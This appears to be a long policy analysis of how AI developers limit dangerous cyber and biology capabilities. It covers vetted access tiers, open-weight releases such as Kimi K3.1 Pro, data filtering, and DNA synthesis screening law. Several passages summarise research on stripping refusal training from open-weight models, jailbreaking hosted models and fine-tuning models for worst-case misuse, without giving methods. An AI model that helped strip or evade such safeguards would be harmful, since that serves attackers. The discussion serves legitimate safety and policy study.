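Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while companies give their registration details. Red Team Access also requires evidence that the applicant does red-team work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Approval allows applicants to test their own systems and to search independently for flaws in other software under its owner's rules. Work for customers needs separate approval.

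In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, and it does not relax its biology filters for security professionals. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which customers accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic also stores conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some organisations are exempt, which protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with fewer records to investigate if something goes wrong. Anthropic plans to offer a system that runs the checks on records in the customer's own storage.

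These checks are better at confirming who someone is than what they intend to do. A dishonest tester with real certificates and a registered business could pass them. Vetting still deters some people, because Anthropic would know whom to report, and it excludes most novices from the higher tiers.

Anthropic also decides whom to trust. It can review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The launch partners included Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, and a rejected security company might wonder whether a competitor had received better treatment. The published criteria are an improvement on the private selection in April, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but neither gives them an independent review. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security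 projects of this kind, which would be a better solution. Government involvement in the top tier provides an outside check, but it also gives officials a say in who counts as trusted.

A thief can also avoid the vetting by taking over an approved account. This is a realistic danger, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's access to Claude for about three weeks. Anthropic has responded with account security rules. The two higher tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in and organisation-controlled devices. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and ban long-lived access keys, which a thief could otherwise keep using. These rules make theft harder, but someone who controls an employee's computer, as the Binance attackers did, may still be able to use the account from there.

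Wider access increases the risk of account theft. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of having its account taken over, Anthropic could expect one theft every five years with 200 organisations and 300 a year with 300,000. Restricting the most dangerous abilities to small groups, while letting almost any security professional use the model for basic defensive work, is therefore a sensible compromise, provided the lower tier withholds what a criminal would most want.

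### Vetted access in biology

Life scientists can now apply for similar access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved researchers use Mythos 5.2 for work that the filters on Fable 5.2 would block. The company names the programme on its product page but doesn't describe its checks there, so its rules are harder to assess than those for cybersecurity.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life sciences research. According to OpenAI, companies can use it after a governance review, and government and public health teams can request reviewed access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further programme for people who build defences against epidemics. OpenAI pays for their use of the model and helps them launch their tools. Applicants can come from any country, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense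 Program* lists suitable projects, including modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures.

One of the first users, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is testing GPT-Rosalind in a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help its scientists find promising countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it in work on enzymes for treatments. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to be able to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days. These plans and early tests show which kinds of users OpenAI trusts, but not yet whether the model improves anyone's defences.

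A five-month head start is less useful in biology than in cybersecurity, because vaccines take longer to produce than software fixes and nobody can vaccinate the public against a pathogen that does not exist yet. The better argument for vetting is that it lets scientists keep working on dangerous organisms while a filter still applies to everyone else. That argument holds only while the restricted model is clearly better than the models anyone can download.

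It also depends on choosing the right institutions. The programmes' first users include well-known American laboratories and an international vaccine body, whose purposes are easy to check. A little-known university in a poorer country might be studying the same virus because people nearby are dying of it. If reviewers treat fame as evidence of safety, they will exclude scientists who have some of the best reasons to ask for help.

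### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld research findings rather than a model. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

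The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that the newest US standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share them. Both companies had planned to take several years to move to those standards but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including the models they use internally, to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

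Anthropic has been more open about discoveries that did not threaten systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common encryption method. Publishing such results helps cryptographers avoid weak designs, but publishing a practical attack on cryptography that banks or hospitals rely on would help attackers first, because replacing it across the internet takes years.

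A discovery is easier to keep secret than a product, because only a few people need to know it and no customer has to use it. But two companies found these weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory may find them too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to look for. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

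Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting warnings from government and industry, during which the price of Bitcoin fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, while another official statement the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, but the companies could not explain why without revealing evidence that would help attackers. Other organisations therefore have to decide how quickly to replace their encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

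## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of open-weight models

A company can filter, monitor, vet or ban users only while its model runs on servers it controls. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up that control over Kimi K3.1 Pro by publishing the model's parameters. A month later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among open-weight models. Moonshot would be unable to police what people did with their copies, so it had tried to make the model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

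### What a developer gives up

People who download a model can run it without the provider's classifiers. The developer never sees their conversations and has no account to ban. Refusal training is part of the parameters, so it comes with the download, but it is shallow. Clifford mentions a study in which researchers removed it from several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Those models are old, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found little improvement in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that anyone with the parameters can often reverse such training easily.

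Many users would not need to. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), on hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of the next version, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

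Some hosted models are poorly protected too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But a provider can fix a hosted model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the official download and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. Before releasing the model, the developer therefore has to consider what people may later learn to do with it, including with tools that do not exist yet.

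The model's size offers some temporary protection. K3.1 Pro is about as large as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty of the largest graphics cards sold for home computers can hold. Most people will therefore use it through a company that rents out servers, and that company could screen requests. This protection fades as smaller models improve. In August 2025, *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that models running on a home computer could match the best models after a year or less.

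### Moonshot's experiment

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever leads to success. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as it scaled up this training. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

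Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and compared the two. Moonshot's internal test measures how often a model can build a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
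| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Percentages near 100 can hide real differences, so odds (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) are a fairer comparison. K3.1 Pro's odds of success were 19 times K3's without the removal and about 8.5 times with it. The removal looks considerably more effective on this measure, but the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

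The filter's effect also shrinks if an attacker can run the model again. If a second round of three attempts were as likely to succeed as the first, the released model would solve 96% of the tasks and the unfiltered one 99%. But a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the gap would close more slowly.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came from broad programming data. The claim that nobody did so deliberately is a little generous, since the practice tasks included security exercises. The explanation about programming data fits the results well, because most of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security material. But some of that material may have slipped through, and K3 had presumably learned from similar material before the filtering began.

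Moonshot says that it did not want open-weight models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that the public has had for at least three months. Maier points out that this comparison was based on an internal test, which outsiders could not check. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since provided a partial check, finding that the two models performed about equally on three simulated computer networks and that neither completed the hardest one.

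That result supports Moonshot's claim about timing, since Mythos 5 dates from June. But the company's reasoning has a weakness, because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to organisations it trusted, whereas anyone can download K3.1 Pro. A model that is less capable than the best hosted models can still be the best one available to someone every provider would refuse.

K3 had been much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July on a simulated 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target software, while the leading models did so on about 20 of them. Fifteen weeks passed between that assessment and the release of K3.1 Pro's parameters.

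If DeepSeek's model, which solves 85.7% of the tasks, was already available to download, Moonshot's release at 81% added little to what attackers could do. Even the unfiltered version would have scored only about five percentage points higher than DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's filter would have done more to limit attackers if DeepSeek had used one too.

### Models that never learned the biology

A year earlier, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) had tested filtering under more favourable conditions. The researchers used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch. The resulting models knew little about the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further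 training as models that existing methods had protected only after their initial training.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can still work after a model is downloaded. Refusal training leaves dangerous information in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the training. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to supply it, and a novice may be unable to find or recognise the right material.

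O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the conversation, for example because a search tool had fetched it. Filtering therefore protects best against a model supplying knowledge that is hard to find online, and much less against it explaining a document the user already has. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters each, about one four-hundredth as many as K3. A much larger model might infer more from the biology that remained in the training data after filtering.

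Moonshot's result may be weaker partly because the company filtered only the later stages of training, but the subject probably matters more. Much of what makes biology dangerous is specialist knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. A model cannot work out the outcome of a laboratory experiment from general reading, the way it might work out the answer to a puzzle, so leaving out the few papers that report the outcome can keep the model from learning it.

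Hacking requires much the same skills as ordinary programming. A programmer who repairs software has to find where the code does something its author didn't intend, and an attacker looks for the same thing. If a developer deleted every document that mentions hacking from the training data, the model would still learn most of the skill from the enormous amount of material on writing and debugging software. Deleting that material too would make the model bad at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

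Claude Fable 5 became skilled at predicting changes to a virus's shell without specific training, so some biological ability also comes with general progress. If models increasingly reason their way to results they once had to read, filtering will become less effective in biology too. For now, it still looks worthwhile there, particularly since a developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted scientists. Maier describes no similar removal of biological material from K3.1 Pro, although the evidence for filtering is strongest in biology.

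### How many months behind

A safeguard on a hosted model can keep an ability out of reach only until an equivalent open-weight model arrives. Raschka measures the gap between the two releases by counting back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first day that a publicly available hosted model had an equal score. For K3.1 Pro the gap was 64 days at release. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

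Estimates of how far open-weight models trail hosted ones are mostly longer for hacking than for general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier hosted models. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found the opposite in GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in general ability but only four in hacking.

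| Estimate | Date | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | 5 months |

The last figure is the time from Mythos 5 in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. Because the estimates use different tests and models, a range of three to seven months is about as precise as the evidence allows. None of the estimates measures biology separately, but SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading hosted models on biological tasks. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

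It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate the lag at 4.4 months. That length has been doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for hosted ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Two short trends are weak evidence for that projection, however, and AISI judged in December that the gap in hacking had stayed roughly the same.

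A lag of a few months has different consequences in different fields. In cybersecurity, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the better tools at any moment. If hosted models stay five months ahead and their safeguards hold, defenders can use a model five months newer than the one attackers have, and they could keep that advantage indefinitely. With a pathogen, the danger may instead come when models first reach some fixed level of ability. Filtering hosted models then delays the danger only once, by the few months until open-weight models catch up, and after that the filter protects almost nobody.

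In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes the harder view for cybersecurity as well. Uren reads a warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking abilities to people with good intentions. That is probably correct, but "moot" goes too far, because restricting Mythos Preview still gave some defenders a useful head start.

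### The case for open release and the case against

The benefits of open release are easy to underrate in a discussion of weapons. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. AISI adds that organisations can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. A hospital could use one without sending patients' records to another company.

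Open-weight models also support safety research. Some of AISI's work requires access to a model's parameters, and outside researchers must be able to alter a model to test whether its safeguards survive tampering.

The case for open models is also political. Under vetted access, a few companies decide which scientists and security firms may use the strongest tools. Mozilla presents open models as a way for people to own their tools instead of renting them. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the concentration of power ranked second, behind the category that included cyberattacks and weapons. A policy that reduces one of these dangers by increasing the other therefore needs a strong justification.

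Supporters also argue that open-weight models help defenders. Moonshot gives the example of teams that want to check old software that rarely gets a security review. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics within a week as a criminal group can.

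The evidence on speed favours Papadatos. Epoch AI lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired those flaws, which is more than most small organisations manage, but an attacker with a downloaded model could still have struck before the repairs reached users.

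Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". For this to work, every capable developer would have to comply. As an invented example, suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Halving every developer's chance would still leave it at about 40%. Everyone's safety depends largely on the most careless developer, and restraint by the others mainly delays the publication of a dangerous model.

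The recent Chinese releases come close to this situation. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. Someone who wants a downloadable model for hacking can choose the one from the less cautious developer.

Supporters can reply that this shows restraint is futile, but that would be true only if the delay had no value. The benefits Mozilla describes also rarely depend on the most dangerous abilities. A speech model for te reo Māori or a cassava app can work without the ability to attack networks or any knowledge of virology. One can therefore favour open release for the great majority of models and oppose it for the first one that would give substantial help with a pandemic weapon. This distinction is harder to draw for hacking, because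 people who repair old software need the same ability as attackers.

### Testing for the worst case

Testing an open-weight model only as released reveals too little, because anyone can alter it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tried to estimate how dangerous the larger one could become if malicious users modified it. They trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with other open-weight models. The altered versions were still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. The researchers concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance it.

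*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's hosted model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that its release changed little, even though near-expert answers were now available to anyone. The later Active Site trial was somewhat reassuring, since novices who used o3 and similar models were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than those who did not.

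Worst-case testing is still much better than testing the published version alone, and other developers of open-weight models should copy it. But the result applies only to the methods known at the time, while the release is permanent. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A company that hosts its model can respond to an uncertain result by adding safeguards and watching how people use it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to decide once whether to release it.

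Zhang proposes that developers specify which attackers they have in mind before any test. Many safety policies leave this vague, so two companies can reach different conclusions if one imagines a lone student and the other a funded team. The proposed attacker profile has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each has several levels, based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybercrime.

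The attacker profile would change how a developer tests. A beginner with a laptop and a weekend could not run a model the size of K3.1 Pro at home, and refusals might stop them. A small group with rented servers and a year to work could remove the refusals and keep trying, so a test limited to one afternoon of questions would badly underestimate how much the model could help them. Time matters especially for open-weight models because no one can cut off access during a slow project. But even a precise profile does not determine how much risk is acceptable, a question Zhang leaves to later work.

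Developers could also let outsiders test a model before publishing its parameters. Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, scheduled the release of the parameters for about two weeks after the launch because of the cybersecurity risk. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but maintainers need far longer to fix the vulnerabilities it can find.

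Independent results have also tended to arrive late. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the parameters. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release, and AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 nearly five weeks after K3.1 Pro became available to download. Defenders can still use tests done after release to learn what to prepare for, but those tests come too late to influence the decision to release.

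## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Moonshot cannot see what people do with their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a model on its own produces only text and code. Building a virus from its genetic sequence also requires physical genetic material, which laboratories commonly buy from companies that make DNA to order. *Synthesis screening* means checking the customer and the sequence before making and shipping an order. The check works the same way whether the customer got help from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

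Screening therefore holds up well when a person refused by a hosted model switches to an open-weight model, because they will still need the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. When the US government revised its advice to the industry, it similarly reasoned that people who intend harm no longer need access to the natural organism, because companies now make genetic material to order (Federal Register, 2023). Screening does nothing about cyberattacks and little about a state that can make its own DNA.

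### How a company checks an order

The provider first confirms who the customer is. Software then compares the order with a list of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If nothing matches, the order can go ahead. Otherwise, a human expert reviews it, and the provider asks whether the customer is a legitimate researcher and what the material is for. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent policies largely agree on this tiered approach, with identity checks for everyone and further questions only for sensitive orders.

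Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry body, the expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Member companies keep records for eight years, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The US government's guidance recommends the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under one of the main laws on biological weapons.

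A DNA company can judge a doubtful request better than a chatbot's provider can, because it has a delivery address and usually the name of an institution, and it can call someone there before shipping. This resembles the outside evidence that Koblentz wanted in Anthropic's biological cases, though someone with harmful intent at a credible institution could still pass. Screening is most useful against people who have no affiliation with a laboratory, who are also most likely to need a model's help.

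### Two decades of voluntary practice

In 2002 researchers in New York State reported that they had chemically synthesized poliovirus. One of them said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could make a biological weapon without a sample of the real virus. A few companies were screening orders by then or began soon after, but they were not required to. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Scientists had helped choose a fragment that would pose as little hazard as possible.

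Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common checks, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Three years later, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human expert review with an automatic comparison of orders against a preselected list that they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months after criticism, then helped to found the IGSC, whose protocol kept expert review.

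The government's first guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 review found that most companies followed it. But Mehta and Hopkins report that smaller providers were still inconsistent in 2024, and some US companies ship orders without any checks, according to a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A voluntary system can cover most of the market and still fail, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

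The government then tried to use its research funding to promote screening. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that followed the framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote the framework to cover ordinary suppliers, contract laboratories and makers of *benchtop synthesizers*, machines that produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

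The US framework for screening synthetic DNA orders had hardly any time to work. Its first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework before the first stage was due. On 5 May 2025, he signed a new order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to look beyond federally funded research. Officials missed the deadline by 15 months.

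### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it in detail. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders above a short minimum length, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

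The new rules are considerably stronger than the framework they replace, which relied heavily on companies vouching for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set the standards, maintain the list of sequences, and test screening systems and suppliers by posing as an adversary. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which universities will probably take seriously.

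The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. That figure understates the gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be applying for a federal grant.

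It could still protect against others if suppliers decide that one procedure for all customers is simpler than two. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. But as NTI points out, suppliers are not required to extend their checks to private customers, and a company that sells only to them has little reason to start checking.

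NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties, which depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time and does not know whether it will get the money. He still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. A future president could revise the policy without asking Congress, as happened with the 2024 framework.

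### A bill that would cover every buyer

Congress could close the gap by regulating the sellers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do so on 29 January 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Congress, 2026) would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to customers in the United States, and to anyone who sells those customers machines for making it. It would apply regardless of who paid for the customer's research or where the seller was based.

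The bill leaves most of the detail to the Department of Commerce, which would have a year to write regulations and would have to review them at least every two years. Providers would have to screen sequences against an official list, giving priority to those that could create a pathogen with pandemic potential. They would also have to verify each customer's identity and legitimate purpose, and have a way to share information about suspicious orders with each other without exposing customers' secrets.

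Auditors would check that companies had screened orders properly, and testers would try at random intervals to get prohibited orders past them. A company that failed would have a grace period to correct the problem, after which the Attorney General could sue. A court could order the violation to stop and award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. Those sums would hurt a start-up more than a large manufacturer. For a large manufacturer, the greater threat would probably be losing its certification and, with it, every federally funded customer.

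The bill has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and AIP's science legislation tracker listed no further action as of April (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). On 31 August, members of the House introduced a bipartisan bill on the same subject, and it is also in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). On 12 November, NTI asked sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to enact the result early in the next Congress. Both bills lapse if the present Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them, so members would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill.

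A milder bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has advanced further and passed the House on 21 July 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). It would have NIST develop screening standards. *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, a summary by the responsible House Science Committee, presents the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Good standards would help companies that want to screen but would not affect those that don't.

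### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the heads of several rival AI companies joined biologists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the full text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

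The letter is more cautious about AI than one might expect from its signatories. It says that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed". It argues that knowledge barriers could erode meaningfully as models improve, but that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Scientists recognised the danger more than two decades ago.

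Its list of signatories supports this. Sayash Kapoor, who criticises attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, signed alongside the executives whose companies restrict their models. This fits his position, since screening is one of the downstream defences that he and Narayanan prefer. Esvelt and Endy signed, as did Emily Leproust, who runs the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience.

The letter also asks providers to record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. S. 3741 does not explicitly require this, although the regulations might. The 2026 policy requires it of certified suppliers. Records are useful even when each order looks innocent by itself. The letter argues that people are less likely to misuse an order if they know it can be traced.

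Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in Fortune that the AI executives were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped create. The letter's proposals would place new duties on another industry and none on AI developers, so one could take a more cynical view of the executives' motives. But leaders of that industry also signed the letter, and the request could be sound even if it is self-interested.

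### Cost, delay and the advantage of size

Companies have worried about the cost of screening from the start. Software can compare sequences cheaply, but expert review takes time, and Epstein and colleagues note that this review became harder to pay for as the price of DNA fell. When the government consulted on new guidance in 2020, respondents broadly supported a wider scope, but some feared higher costs for companies that complied and more work for researchers. Esvelt expects the 2026 policy to greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers at research institutions.

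A uniform rule addresses part of this concern. Companies that screen orders now have to compete with companies that avoid the cost, which is why major manufacturers have asked for regulation that binds everyone. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, supports mandatory screening for all providers that sell to US customers.

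The harder objection is that large companies may welcome rules because small rivals cannot afford them. In an invented example, staff and audits cost any company $100,000 a year, and each order costs another $1 to check. A company with 200,000 orders would pay $1.50 an order, while a start-up with 2,000 orders would pay $51. Mehta and Hopkins take this risk seriously and recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small company can buy the checks instead of building its own system. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with synthesis companies, argues that uniform standards can support innovation and prevent incumbents from shaping the rules to suit themselves.

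Free tools already reduce the cost of screening. SecureDNA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, compares orders with its database while both remain encrypted. The encryption also addresses a commercial concern, since an order can reveal what the customer is working on. The Common Mechanism, another free system, is open source. Both still require an expert to decide what a match means, so a small company would still have some fixed costs.

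S. 3741 is meant to limit delay by allowing faster review for institutions with a record of legitimate work, and exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products. Both are sensible, though the first would favour well-known universities over new laboratories, much as vetted access to AI models does. The bill would also offer companies government help with ambiguous results, but it would give rejected customers no right of appeal. The government declined to add one to its 2010 guidance because companies may already refuse orders for many reasons. That reason is less satisfactory when a company refuses an order because of a legal duty and every competitor uses the same list.

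### Britain, Europe and New Zealand

| Measure | Status | Who must screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of 2026 | In full force from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of research funding |
| US bill S. 3741 | In committee | Anyone who makes and sells DNA to US customers | Audits, damages of up to $750,000 |
| UK guidance of 2024 | Published | Nobody; screening is voluntary | None |
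| EU Biotech Act | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell DNA in the EU | Audits, fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Stalled as of March 2026 | Private providers | Regulators to set the procedures |

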